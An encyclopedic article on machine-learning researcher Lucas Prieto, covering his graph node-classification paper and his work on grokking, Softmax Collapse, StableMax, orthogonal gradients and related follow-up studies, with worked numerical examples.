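# Lucas Prieto: research on grokking, training dynamics and superposition

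## Education, doctoral programme and first paper

Lucas Prieto is a machine-learning researcher at Imperial College London. He studies how neural networks change during training and how they represent what they have learned. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are tuned on example data during training. His best-known work, *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), written with Barsbey and colleagues, traces failures of "grokking", a kind of delayed learning, to rounding errors in computer arithmetic. He is also first author of *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), written with Stevinson and colleagues, on how networks store features that tend to occur together.

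The computer-science bibliography dblp listed four separate works on its page *Lucas Prieto* in November 2025. Little is public about his life beyond a brief profile from his doctoral centre and another from his research group.

### From Glasgow to Imperial

Prieto took a bachelor's degree in computing science and mathematics at the University of Glasgow and a master's in data science at the University of Amsterdam. After his master's, he worked as a research data scientist at the company Socialdatabase from 2022 to 2023, according to his profile (*Lucas Prieto*) at his doctoral centre, the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI. He then went to Imperial for a PhD.

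Neither profile gives a start date. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI (2023) announced that it had taken in 20 students in October 2023. He may have started then, since he had a job that ended that year, but the announcement doesn't name the students, so this is only a reasonable guess. If so, he would finish in 2027, because the centre's overview, *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI* (2019), describes a four-year programme. In spring 2026, the members' page of the CIRCLE Group, his research group at Imperial, still listed him as a PhD student and did not mention a thesis or a later post.

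According to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *PhD programme*, the centre funds PhD students at King's College London and Imperial to work on symbolic AI as a route to safe and trustworthy AI. Symbolic AI systems reason with explicit rules and statements. Meroño Peñuela circulated a call for 2022 entry that offered 12 fully funded places.

In a three-sentence statement for the centre, Prieto describes his work as extracting "interpretable and symbolic representations" from the noisy ones inside neural networks. His reason is that being able to understand and trust AI systems could open up useful applications and "alleviate the risks of deploying systems we don't fully understand". He doesn't name a particular risk or say how large he thinks it is. The group's page lists his interests as interpretable features and structures in deep learning models, and how these relate to compression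 and generalisation (performance on data the model has not seen). This second description, which doesn't use the word "symbolic", fits his papers better.

Three colleagues recur on those papers. Tolga Birdal, an associate professor in computer vision and machine learning, leads the CIRCLE group and works mainly on geometric and topological methods, according to Imperial College London's *Dr Tolga Birdal*. Pedro Mediano is an associate professor in neural computation in the same department, according to Imperial College London's *Dr Pedro Mediano*. He describes his research as combining consciousness science, information theory, complexity science and machine learning. Melih Barsbey, a postdoctoral researcher in Birdal's group, has degrees in psychology and a doctorate in computer engineering. He studies how far a model can be compressed while remaining robust.

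Neither of Prieto's profiles lists a supervisor, but his main supervisor is at Imperial, because the centre registers each student at the main supervisor's university. Birdal and Mediano may supervise him, as they share senior authorship of the grokking paper and are the last two names on the 2026 paper.

### Classifying nodes with very few parameters

Prieto's first paper, *Parameter Efficient Node Classification on Homophilic Graphs*, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in March 2023. His co-authors were Jeroen den Boef and Joran Cornelisse of Socialdatabase, and Paul Groth of the University of Amsterdam.

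*Parameter Efficient Node Classification on Homophilic Graphs*, by Prieto, Den Boef and colleagues, is about graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as people who follow one another or papers that cite one another. In node classification, some nodes come with labels and the task is to predict the labels of the rest. The main test uses ogbn-arxiv, a standard dataset of 169,343 scientific papers with 1,166,243 citations between them. Each paper comes with a list of numbers that summarises its text, and the labels are 40 subject areas.

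The usual tool is a graph neural network. In each layer, every node receives a weighted average of its neighbours' numbers, and learned weights then transform the result. Each additional layer carries information across one more link. Because learned weights sit between the rounds of averaging, the computer must redo the averaging at every training step, which takes a lot of computation on a large graph.

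Prieto and his co-authors argued that much of this effort is unnecessary when a graph is homophilic, that is, when linked nodes tend to have the same label. Papers mostly cite papers in their own field. If so, plain averaging with nothing to learn should do most of the job. Earlier researchers had already moved in this direction. One method, Correct & Smooth, runs an ordinary classifier first and then spreads its errors, and the known labels, across the graph. Another, SIGN, averages in several different ways, trains a model on each and combines them. The new method, Graph Non-Parametric Diffusion or GNPD, borrows from both:

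1. A linear model predicts each node's label from that node's own numbers and ignores the graph. The output is a probability for every class, P.
2. On the training nodes the true labels Y are available, so the method computes the error E = Y − P. It spreads this error along the edges for k rounds and adds a scaled version to the predictions, giving P + s·SᵏE, where S is the averaging matrix and s the scale. It then spreads the corrected predictions in the same way. The thinking is that a classifier that gets one paper wrong has probably made a similar mistake on that paper's neighbours.
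3. A second classifier takes the original, corrected and smoothed probabilities, together with the number of links into and out of each node. Its job is to repair errors that purely local averaging introduces. In the light version this is another linear model, whose output goes back through the first model along with the original text numbers. A heavier version uses boosted decision trees.
4. Two last rounds of averaging follow, this time with the true labels filled in on the training nodes.

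Unlike Correct & Smooth, GNPD does not spread true labels in the second step. If it did, the second classifier could have copied the training labels from its input and learned nothing useful for the unlabelled nodes. GNPD also drops "spectral embeddings", extra coordinates that summarise the graph's structure for each node and are the slowest part of Correct & Smooth to compute. The paper reports that without them, information should travel only three to six links, whereas the original method used 100 rounds of spreading.

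There is one further refinement. Some fields cite outsiders much more than others do, so the method measures homophily separately for each class. It counts the edges that leave the class (external) and those that stay within it (internal), and computes

EI = (external − internal) / (external + internal),

which is −1 for a class that links only to itself and +1 for one that links only to others. Messages from a node then carry a weight proportional to 1 − λ·EI, so that more inward-looking classes count for more. Raising λ from 0 to 0.4 lifted accuracy on ogbn-arxiv from 72.65% to 73.50%.

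The main comparison on that dataset, averaged over ten runs, came out like this:

| Method | Test accuracy | Learned parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct & Smooth, linear model | 71.18% | 15,400 |
| Graph convolutional network | 71.74% | 110,120 |
| SIGN | 71.95% | 3,566,128 |
| Correct & Smooth, small neural network and spectral embeddings | 73.12% | 175,656 |
| GNPD, linear version | 73.51% | 15,400 |
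| Best model then available without extra text data | 74.31% | 1,513,294 |

GNPD came within a percentage point of the best model with about 1% of its parameters. The table lists 15,400 parameters for GNPD, which is a little odd because it lists the same number for the plain linear version of Correct & Smooth, which has one linear model fewer. This hardly matters, since the larger models have so many more parameters.

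Using better numerical summaries of each paper's text raised accuracy to 74.76% without adding parameters. Prieto and his co-authors concluded that on graphs like this, better information about each node helps more than more sophisticated processing of the links. The best system with extra text reached 76.33%, but it needed nearly 2.7 million parameters.

The first linear model alone reaches 52.32% accuracy. Correcting and smoothing its predictions raises this to 71.5%, so nearly all of the gain comes from averaging with no learned weights. The second classifier then lowers accuracy to 69.74%, and the final smoothing raises it to 73.50%. Without the second classifier, the final smoothing leaves accuracy at only 69.09%. The paper's explanation is that more smoothing harms predictions that are already smooth, while the second classifier, which does not use the graph, makes them uneven enough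 for another round to help.

Results on other graphs were more mixed. On Citeseer, a small citation graph, GNPD scored 79.32% against 76.42% for the best baseline. On Pubmed it led by a negligible 0.03 points. On ogbn-products, a graph of about 2.4 million nodes, it scored 82.80% and lost to a version of Correct & Smooth at 84.18%, because that version scales its corrections in a way GNPD cannot use. GNPD took about half as long to train as the closest version of Correct & Smooth on ogbn-arxiv, and a tenth as long on ogbn-products. The authors did not compare running times more widely, and they expect the method to work only on homophilic graphs.

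### Training, loss and grokking

The graph paper is not about grokking. At Imperial, Prieto turned to the training process, and his work there depends on a few details of how training runs.

A classifier ends by giving each possible answer a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With three answers and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

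Classifiers are usually trained to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which measures how bad a prediction is. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. If the first answer above is correct, the loss is −log(0.67), or about 0.41. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. In exact arithmetic the probability always stays below 1, because the exponentials of the wrong answers are never quite zero, so the loss can always go a little lower.

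Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers it. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. At each step the computer moves every weight a small distance the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For cross-entropy loss, the part of the gradient that reaches each logit has a very simple form. It is the probability of that answer, minus 1 if the answer is the correct one. In the example this gives −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so a step of training pushes the correct logit up and the other two down. The push weakens as the network becomes more confident.

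A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so a low training loss does not guarantee good answers on new data. A network overfits when it is near-perfect on the training set but poor on a test set it has never seen. Researchers discourage this with methods called regularisation. A common one is weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, so that a weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps increasing its size.

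In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described neural networks that reached perfect accuracy on their training data, performed poorly on test data for a long time, and then suddenly improved on the test data as training continued. This delayed improvement on unseen data is called grokking. It is an exception to the ordinary view of overfitting, which holds that more training won't help a network that has memorised its training set and still fails the test. The word comes from a 1961 novel by Robert Heinlein, where, as Kolber (2025) explains in *Grokking*, it means to understand something fully and deeply.

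Researchers mostly study the effect on small arithmetic problems. In the version Prieto and colleagues use most, the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and has to output their sum modulo 113, which is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 80 and 50, the answer is 17. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trains on 40% of them and is tested on the rest. Each number is entered as a row of 113 digits, all zeros except for a single 1, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes just before 6. Memorising the training pairs is easy in this format, but it doesn't help with the test pairs, where a guess is right less than 1% of the time. To do well on those, the network has to learn a general method of addition.

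Whether grokking happens depends heavily on the amount of data and on weight decay. With enough training pairs, it can happen without any regularisation. With fewer, researchers had seen it only when they added regularisation, usually weight decay; otherwise test accuracy never improved. Several groups therefore tried to explain grokking through weight decay. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued that weight decay favours simpler solutions, which generalise better, and Ziming Liu and colleagues argued that generalisation needs the overall size of the weights to fall within a narrow range. These accounts left it unclear why generalisation takes so long and why it so often never happens without regularisation.

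## The January 2025 paper on grokking and rounding errors

Prieto and colleagues released *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* in January 2025 and presented it at the ICLR conference that year. The paper offers a single explanation for both problems. Once a network has memorised its training data, it can easily lower the loss further by scaling up all its logits. This changes none of its answers, so test accuracy stays the same. If the logits keep growing for long enough, rounding errors in the softmax wipe out the main training signal and learning stops.

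### Earlier explanations

In the best-known example of this delay from Power and colleagues, a small network learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible pairs. Its training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs took nearly a million steps to catch up. That run used no weight decay, but in other experiments grokking depended on it. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind today's language models, on addition modulo 113. With weight decay, it grokked when trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs and generalised straight away with 60% or more. A typical run without weight decay never grokked.

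Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, used their narrow range of weight sizes to explain the delay, arguing that a network with larger weights generalises only after weight decay shrinks them into that range. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that the generalising mechanism is slower to learn than the memorising one but produces larger logits for the same weight norm (the overall size of the weights), so weight decay gradually favours it. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argued that a network first fits the data with its internal features almost unchanged ("lazy" training) and only later learns better ones ("rich" training).

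Kumar and colleagues also showed a network grokking without weight decay while its weight norm increased, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that requires the weights to shrink. But they used squared error instead of cross-entropy. Squared error penalises the squared distance between the network's outputs and fixed targets.

### Softmax Collapse

Computers keep only a fixed number of significant digits for each number. The common format float32 keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. When a computer adds a very small number to a much larger one, the small number can fall below the last digit that the format keeps, and the result is just the larger number again. This is an absorption error. By the paper's definition, it happens when the exponents of the two numbers differ by at least the number of digits kept. In float32, adding anything below 2⁻²³, about 0.00000012, to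 1 should therefore leave 1 unchanged. (The real limit is about half that, because computers round to the nearest number they can store.)

A classifier with three possible answers, of which the first is correct, might produce logits of (10, 0, 0). Standard software first subtracts the largest logit from each, which leaves the probabilities the same and stops the exponentials from becoming too large to store. The softmax sum is then 1 + e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹⁰, or about 1.00009, and the loss is the logarithm of that, about 0.00009. With logits of (20, 0, 0), each small term is e⁻²⁰, about 0.000000002. Adding terms this small to 1 in float32 gives exactly 1, so the loss is exactly 0.

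Prieto and colleagues named this Softmax Collapse. It occurs for a training example when

e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ) ≐ e^(z_y),

where z_y is the correct answer's logit and ≐ means "equal in the computer's arithmetic". The computed probability of the correct answer is then 1, so the gradient on its logit, which is that probability minus 1, is exactly zero.

The true gradient in the example is only about −0.000000004, but losing it matters because most of these experiments use Adam, a version of gradient descent that scales each weight's step according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. Adam can therefore move a weight a useful distance even when its gradient is tiny, but not when the gradient is exactly zero.

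Later work by Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, confirmed the error and put precise limits on it. In float32, collapse begins when the correct logit exceeds the others by about 16.6. In float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, the limit is about 36.7. (With several wrong answers, the comparison is with the logarithm of their summed exponentials.)

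Prieto and colleagues tested whether collapse stops grokking by training a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113, without weight decay. They used 40%, 60% or 70% of the pairs for training and computed the softmax in float16, float32 or float64. Over 20,000 epochs (passes through the training data), they counted how many training examples had collapsed.

With the larger training sets, test accuracy began to climb and then stopped when collapse set in. This happened earlier in float32 than in float64, and float16 did worse still. With 40% of the pairs, collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all, even in float64, which is the familiar case of a network that memorises and never groks. The experiment is convincing because it changes the number of digits while keeping the task, the network and the loss function the same. Ordinary gradient descent with a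 learning rate that rose as the gradient shrank produced a similar pattern, so the effect isn't peculiar to Adam.

Under collapse, the logits of the wrong answers still receive small gradients, because the computer can store a very small number when it does not have to add it to 1. To test whether losing the correct answer's gradient was enough to stop learning, the team took a network that would normally generalise and multiplied the correct answer's logit by zero at every step from epoch 6,000. Test accuracy stopped improving, much as it does under collapse, while the unmodified network went on to generalise. This is a rather crude imitation of collapse, since setting a logit to zero also changes the probabilities that go into the loss, so the comparison of number formats is better evidence.

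### StableMax

Using more digits only postpones collapse. The underlying difficulty is that exponentials make the terms of the softmax sum enormously unequal, so Prieto and colleagues replaced them. Their StableMax function gives each answer the probability s(x) divided by the sum of s over all the logits, where

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and s(x) = 1/(1 − x) if x < 0.

For logits of (20, 0, 0), the three values of s are 21, 1 and 1. The correct answer gets a probability of 21/23, or about 0.91, and the loss is about 0.09 instead of zero. The correct logit would have to reach nearly 17 million before float32 rounded away the other two terms. For negative logits, s also shrinks more slowly than the exponential. At a logit of −9, s is 0.1, while the exponential is about 0.0001.

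With StableMax and no regularisation, the network grokked addition and multiplication modulo 113 after training on 40% of the pairs. The softmax version had stayed at chance on addition in the same set-up. The StableMax network also grokked sparse parity, with 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples. The task is to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 40 binary digits contain an odd or even number of ones. The weight norm rose substantially in these runs, so a falling norm is not necessary for grokking.

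Adding a penalty on the size of the logits also led to grokking, as did replacing the exponential in the softmax with 1 + x + x²/2. Dividing all the logits by 100,000 only delayed collapse. Label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct answer a little below 100%, prevented collapse but kept the network from generalising fully.

The StableMax evidence has a weakness. The function is equivalent to an ordinary softmax that first shrinks each positive logit x to log(x + 1), so it changes the loss everywhere as well as avoiding the rounding error. In principle, the changed loss could explain the results instead.

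In a cleaner test, Barron and colleagues kept the cross-entropy loss mathematically the same but rewrote the calculation so that small terms are not lost to rounding. When models were trained to compute a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the standard and repaired versions performed alike up to 61% test accuracy. The correct logits then reached the float32 limit. The standard version's accuracy fell to 23% after its loss spiked, while the repaired version's rose to 85%.

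The same team found that StableMax did slightly worse than their repair. On addition modulo 31, networks with StableMax in float32 averaged between 95.6% and 97.3% test accuracy, depending on one of Adam's settings, compared with 99% to 100% for the repaired loss. The diagnosis has held up better than this remedy, though the gaps are small, some are within the variation between runs, and all these networks used weight decay, which StableMax was designed to work without.

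### Naïve loss minimisation

Collapse needs very large logits, which arise partly because these tasks are so easy to memorise. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the usual row of 113 digits for each number with a random string of 14 binary digits, the training pairs became harder to memorise, and training and test accuracy rose together. So the delay comes from how the numbers are encoded rather than from modular addition itself.

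The other part of the reason is visible in the three-answer example. Going from (10, 0, 0) to (20, 0, 0) doubles the logits and lowers the loss, but the network gives the same answer as before. The paper's name for this is naïve loss minimisation, or NLM. A change d to the weights θ counts as NLM if it lowers the total training loss and satisfies

f(θ + d; x) = c · f(θ; x) for every input x,

where f gives the network's logits and c is a fixed number greater than 1. This always works once every training answer is right. Before that, larger logits also make the wrong answers more costly.

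In many networks, scaling up the logits takes nothing more than scaling up the weights. Each layer multiplies its input by its weights. Between layers, a function called ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so doubling what goes in doubles what comes out. A network with two hidden layers has three sets of weights, and doubling all of them multiplies its logits by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Making every weight 1% larger raises the logits by about 3%. The general rule is

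f(cθ; x) = cᴸ f(θ; x),

where L is the number of layers, and networks that obey it are called homogeneous. Bias terms, which are constants added at each layer, break the rule. So do skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer. Even then, scaling up the last layer is usually enough to scale up the logits.

The team measured how closely the training updates aligned with the existing weights, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Soon after the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the similarity rose as high as 0.9 in the output layers, both with and without bias terms. In a one-layer transformer, the alignment was strongest in the weights of the input and output layers.

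Mathematicians already knew that gradients tend to line up with the weights in this way. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li had proved that after a homogeneous network has fitted the training data, it keeps widening the gap between its scores for correct and incorrect answers, relative to the size of its weights. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, but on a real computer the growing logits can cause Softmax Collapse, which stops the improvement early.

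### Removing the scaling with ⊥Grad

If the useless part of each update points along the weights, one can simply remove it. The training rule ⊥Grad (read "ortho-grad") does this by replacing the gradient g with

g⊥ = g − [(θ · g) / (θ · θ)] θ,

where the dots stand for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

Suppose a network has two weights, (3, 4), and the gradient is (−2, −1). Then θ · g = −6 − 4 = −10 and θ · θ = 9 + 16 = 25, so (θ · g) / (θ · θ) = −0.4. Subtracting −0.4 × (3, 4) from the gradient leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which is at right angles to the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary gradient descent would move the weights to (3.2, 4.1) and increase their norm from 5 to about 5.2. ⊥Grad moves them to (3.08, 3.94), and the norm stays at almost exactly 5.

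Prieto and colleagues proved that a small enough step of this kind still lowers the loss, unless the subtraction leaves a gradient of zero. Other researchers had used similar projections for other purposes, such as making training more stable. Prieto and colleagues used theirs to test whether NLM causes the delay.

The training rule seems to remove the usual delay before generalization, at least on the tasks tested. On subtraction modulo 113, a transformer trained without weight decay using ⊥SGD, the version of the rule built on ordinary gradient descent, reached 100% test accuracy within 400 iterations. The Adam version behaved similarly, and the rule also worked for the two-hidden-layer network on addition.

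To compare ⊥Grad fairly with weight decay, the team tried a range of weight decay strengths for one network on modular addition. Stronger weight decay shortened the delay before generalisation up to a point, but at a value of 8 the network no longer generalised fully. ⊥Grad was faster than the best of these values, and it adds no setting of its own to tune. With ⊥Grad, training and test accuracy reached 100% almost together, whereas every network with weight decay overfitted first. StableMax and ⊥Grad gave much less striking results on larger image and language tasks.

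### Weight decay and squared error

On this account, weight decay works because it shrinks the weights along the same direction in which NLM enlarges them. This also helps explain why generalisation is late. For ordinary gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to a penalty on the squared size of the weights. At first, larger weights lower the cross-entropy by more than they add to the penalty, so the scaling continues. Eventually the penalty rises by at least as much as the cross-entropy falls. From then on, only updates that do something other than enlarge the weights can lower the total, and the network starts to generalise.

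Prieto and colleagues directly observed weight decay undoing collapse in an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained networks on 200 images, with starting weights 100 times larger than usual. Almost all the examples collapsed from the beginning. Without weight decay, they stayed collapsed and test accuracy stopped improving. When weight decay was used, the weights shrank, the share of collapsed examples fell and test accuracy jumped.

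Squared error leaves much less room for NLM. If the target for the correct answer is 1, an output of 1 gives a loss of 0 and an output of 2 gives a loss of 1, so making the outputs ever larger soon increases the loss. This would explain why Kumar and colleagues saw grokking without regularisation. But the team also reports that, in the same settings, networks with more than one hidden layer failed to generalise even with squared error. This result counts against the team's broader hypothesis that gradient descent leads to grokking by default unless collapse prevents it. Something else must be stopping the deeper networks from generalising, and the team does not identify it.

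*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (Truong, 2026) provides independent evidence, also from modular addition, that large logits cause the delay. Truong held the weight norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every step, and separately divided the logits by a constant before computing the loss. Raising the norm by 15% made grokking take about 3.4 times as long. Restoring the logits to their original scale, with the norm still raised, removed 83% of the extra delay for modulus 59 and 89% for modulus 97, but hardly affected how quickly the network memorised its training data. Softmax Collapse did not occur in this range of norms, so large logits can evidently slow generalisation well before rounding errors stop it. With squared error, a higher norm had a weaker effect, and the logits did not account for it.

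Boursier and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, still attribute the late jump in test performance to weight decay slowly reducing the weight norm. They support this with a mathematical analysis and experiments on synthetic regression tasks. Their explanation may well be right for those tasks, but a falling norm can't be a general requirement for grokking, because networks with StableMax grok while their norm rises. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* and called the causal link between weight norm and delayed generalisation unclear.

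### What the authors left open

The analysis of naive loss minimisation covers homogeneous and approximately homogeneous networks. Prieto and colleagues observed the same behaviour in networks with bias terms, but left a formal treatment of bias terms and skip connections to future work. They also did not explain why generalisation arrives so suddenly under weight decay. They suggested studying how weight decay changes the effective learning rate, meaning how far each step moves the weights relative to their size.

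They also could not show grokking with the simplest form of gradient descent, which has a fixed learning rate. As the loss falls, the updates become so small that adding them to the weights often changes nothing, which is another absorption error. Adam mostly avoids this, but a small constant in its formula, meant to keep the arithmetic stable, can outweigh very small gradients and end learning before collapse does. The team left open whether collapse causes "slingshots", sudden spikes in the loss that sometimes come before generalisation. Liu, Cao and colleagues later took up this question in *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026).

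## Tests on larger tasks and work on learning rates, 2025 and 2026

Modular addition is a very small task, and the same problems may not matter in ordinary training, where data is plentiful and hard to memorise. In an appendix to the grokking paper, Prieto and colleagues tried StableMax and ⊥Grad on standard image and text tasks. The results were mixed, and StableMax did badly on the two largest tasks.

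### StableMax and ⊥Grad on images and text

For images, the team trained ResNet18, a widely used 18-layer classifier, on three sets of labelled pictures, CIFAR10 (10 classes), CIFAR100 (100 classes) and ImageNet-1k (1,000 classes). For text, they trained GPT2-small, an early OpenAI language model, for a single pass through the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-103. Language models predict the next token (a word or part of one), and the text scores show how often the right token was among the model's top five predictions.

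| Method | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | ImageNet-1k | WikiText-103 (top five) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax loss | 87.17% | 59.98% | 69.33% | 60.48% |
| StableMax loss | 87.01% | 60.63% | 65.87% | 51.85% |
| ⊥Grad | 87.22% | 62.69% | 68.95% | 59.64% |

The results are averages over five runs for the CIFAR tasks and three for the others. ⊥Grad's gain of 2.7 points on CIFAR100 is much larger than the variation between runs, but it was slightly worse than the baseline on ImageNet and text. StableMax lost 3.5 points on ImageNet and 8.6 on text. The team also tried StableMax inside GPT2-small's attention mechanism, which uses a softmax to weight each earlier token, and this lowered the score by about two points.

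These results don't refute the account of grokking. Prieto and colleagues built both methods to test a hypothesis, and preventing Softmax Collapse only helps where it would otherwise harm training. There was probably little of it to prevent here, because the baselines already used weight decay, which restrains the logits, and GPT2-small trained on each passage only once, so it had little chance to memorise the text.

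StableMax also has the drawback of needing much larger logits than softmax to reach high confidence. If all the wrong answers have a logit of 0, giving the right answer 99% probability among ten classes takes a logit of about 6.8 with softmax and 890 with StableMax. With 1,000 classes, the figures are 11.5 and 98,900. Making the wrong logits negative reduces the size required, but StableMax still needs about +313 for the right answer and −313 for all the others. This may be why StableMax did no harm on the CIFAR tasks, did worse on ImageNet and did worst on text, where GPT2-small predicts one of about 50,000 tokens.

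### Slingshots

The grokking paper also left loss spikes unexplained. In 2022 Vimal Thilak and colleagues described a pattern they called the slingshot mechanism. After a network trained with Adam memorises its data, the loss stays near zero for a long time, then spikes, falls back and later spikes again. On modular arithmetic, these spikes often coincide with jumps in test accuracy, so a network can grok without weight decay.

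Prieto and colleagues suggested a link between slingshots and Softmax Collapse. Adam divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so the zero gradients from collapse would shrink that average, and the next nonzero gradient would produce a huge step. That step might move the network away from full collapse and let it resume learning. Their main evidence for this tentative idea was Nanda and colleagues' finding that slingshots can disappear in float64.

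In *Grokking or Glitching?*, a paper in the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Liu and colleagues argue that collapse does cause the spikes. Their explanation starts from the fact that the gradients on the logits should add up to zero. In the earlier example with logits of (20, 0, 0), the exact gradients are about −4 billionths, 2 billionths and 2 billionths. Collapse sets only the first to zero, so the total becomes 4 billionths.

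That small surplus accumulates in the last layer, which has one row of weights for each answer. Normally the average of these rows, W, doesn't move, because the pushes on different rows cancel. Under collapse they no longer cancel, and with ordinary gradient descent W changes at each step by about

ΔW = −(ηε / K) μ,

where μ is the average activity of the layer below, K is the number of answers, ε is the total probability still on the wrong answers and η is the learning rate. Once W has moved away from zero, training also pushes the activity below in the direction opposite to W. The two therefore reinforce each other, and Liu and colleagues proved that both grow exponentially while pointing in opposite directions. They call this Numerical Feature Inflation. The proof assumes an idealised late stage of training, in which all examples of a class produce nearly the same activity.

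The growth eventually reduces the correct logit's lead for some examples. When that lead drops below the collapse threshold, the missing gradient returns. In the team's estimate, the typical gradient jumps from 0.000000003 to 0.00000012. Adam's running average is still tiny, so each weight moves by about 0.0004, some 40 times as far as before the spike. The predictions become almost random and the loss rises sharply.

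The experiments support this well. Computing only the loss in float64 removed the spikes, with the weights still in float32. Subtracting the average from the logit gradients at each step also removed them. This second test is particularly useful because it targets the surplus itself, restoring the zero total without adding precision. The spikes appeared in six of seven combinations of network and task, including all 20 CIFAR10 runs with four kinds of network. The exception was ResNet18, where the probability on the wrong answers fell too fast for the feedback to build up.

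This work supports Prieto's diagnosis of the rounding error but differs on its effects. Prieto's account is that collapse ends learning and slingshots may be a way out, while Liu and colleagues argue that collapse itself sets off the growth that produces the slingshot. On modular division, test accuracy rose with each spike and reached 100% after 500,000 training steps, so collapse doesn't always stop generalisation permanently. Prieto and colleagues also described slingshots as specific to adaptive methods such as Adam. When Liu and colleagues switched to plain gradient descent with a very large learning rate after the loss had reached zero, a spike still came at about the same time, but the network then diverged instead of recovering.

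Barron and colleagues reached the same diagnosis with a different approach, and their repaired cross-entropy also eliminated the spikes. They found that a spike can help or hurt depending on how the network controls its weights. With weight decay, spikes only hurt. On addition modulo 31, the standard loss averaged 94% test accuracy and the repaired one 100%. In networks that normalise their activity before the output layer and use no weight decay, a spike enlarges the weights, which makes later steps relatively smaller, as a cut in the learning rate would. This may be why slingshots looked helpful in the original experiments.

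They also explained why the problem occurs with Adam's usual settings. Adam adds a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸, to the number it divides by. With weight decay, the correct logit's lead should stop growing at about ln(1/constant), or 18.4. This is just above the float32 collapse limit of 16.6, so the network reaches the limit shortly before it would have settled. A constant of 10⁻⁷ gives 16.1, just below the limit, and the standard loss settles without spiking.

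### How far the effect reaches

Liu and colleagues saw slingshots on the full CIFAR10 training set of 50,000 images as well as on subsets of 200, provided that each step used all the images. Ordinary training uses small random batches, whose noise makes it unlikely that every example collapses at the same time. With batches of 256, about half the examples still had a loss of exactly zero after a million steps. The last layer kept drifting, but less noticeably, and no spike occurred.

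In a language model with 110 million parameters, roughly 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each training step had a loss of exactly zero. Many belonged to predictable strings such as "example.org". However, computing the loss with more precision made the logits grow faster in this model. After 100,000 steps, the mean logit was 183 with float32 and 498 with float64. Liu and colleagues think that logits grow in language models mainly because some words are far more common than others, and that rounding errors partly limit this growth. So collapse does occur in language models, but there is no sign yet that preventing it would improve them.

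Truong extended the evidence about large logits to a transformer, though still on modular addition. With the weight norm held at a raised level, dividing the logits by a larger constant cut the time to grok from 16,100 to 3,500 steps. In the hardest setting, the logits grew past 1,000 after grokking, much like the uncontrolled growth Prieto and colleagues described.

StableMax is also the training loss in *Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026), for models that solve Sudoku, mazes and the abstract grid puzzles of the ARC benchmark. This use doesn't test the theory behind StableMax, because good scores on those puzzles wouldn't show that softmax would have collapsed.

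Some researchers look for explanations of grokking in the structure of the weights rather than in the computer's arithmetic. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) tracks a number, α, that describes how steeply the sizes of each layer's strongest patterns fall off. During grokking, α approaches 2. Without weight decay, test accuracy later collapses as α drops below 2 in at least one layer. With a little weight decay, both α and accuracy level off. The drop in α could become a useful warning sign, but this correlation does not show what causes either change. Rounding errors could even be part of what alters the weights.

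### Large learning rates

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They found that larger learning rates tend to produce networks that are both less easily misled by spurious correlations and easier to compress. They presented the paper, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, at the computer-vision conference ICCV.

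A spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that doesn't hold elsewhere. If most training photographs of camels show a desert, a network may learn to recognise sand, and then call a cow on a beach a camel. A robust network relies on the animal itself, not the background. To measure robustness, the team mostly used test sets in which the misleading cue is unrelated to the right answer.

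Compressibility here means how well a network keeps its accuracy after pruning, the removal of some of its units. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the network has kept half of it. The team measured the share kept after removing 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the units, and combined the results into a prunability score. A score near 1 means that the network loses almost no accuracy when pruned.

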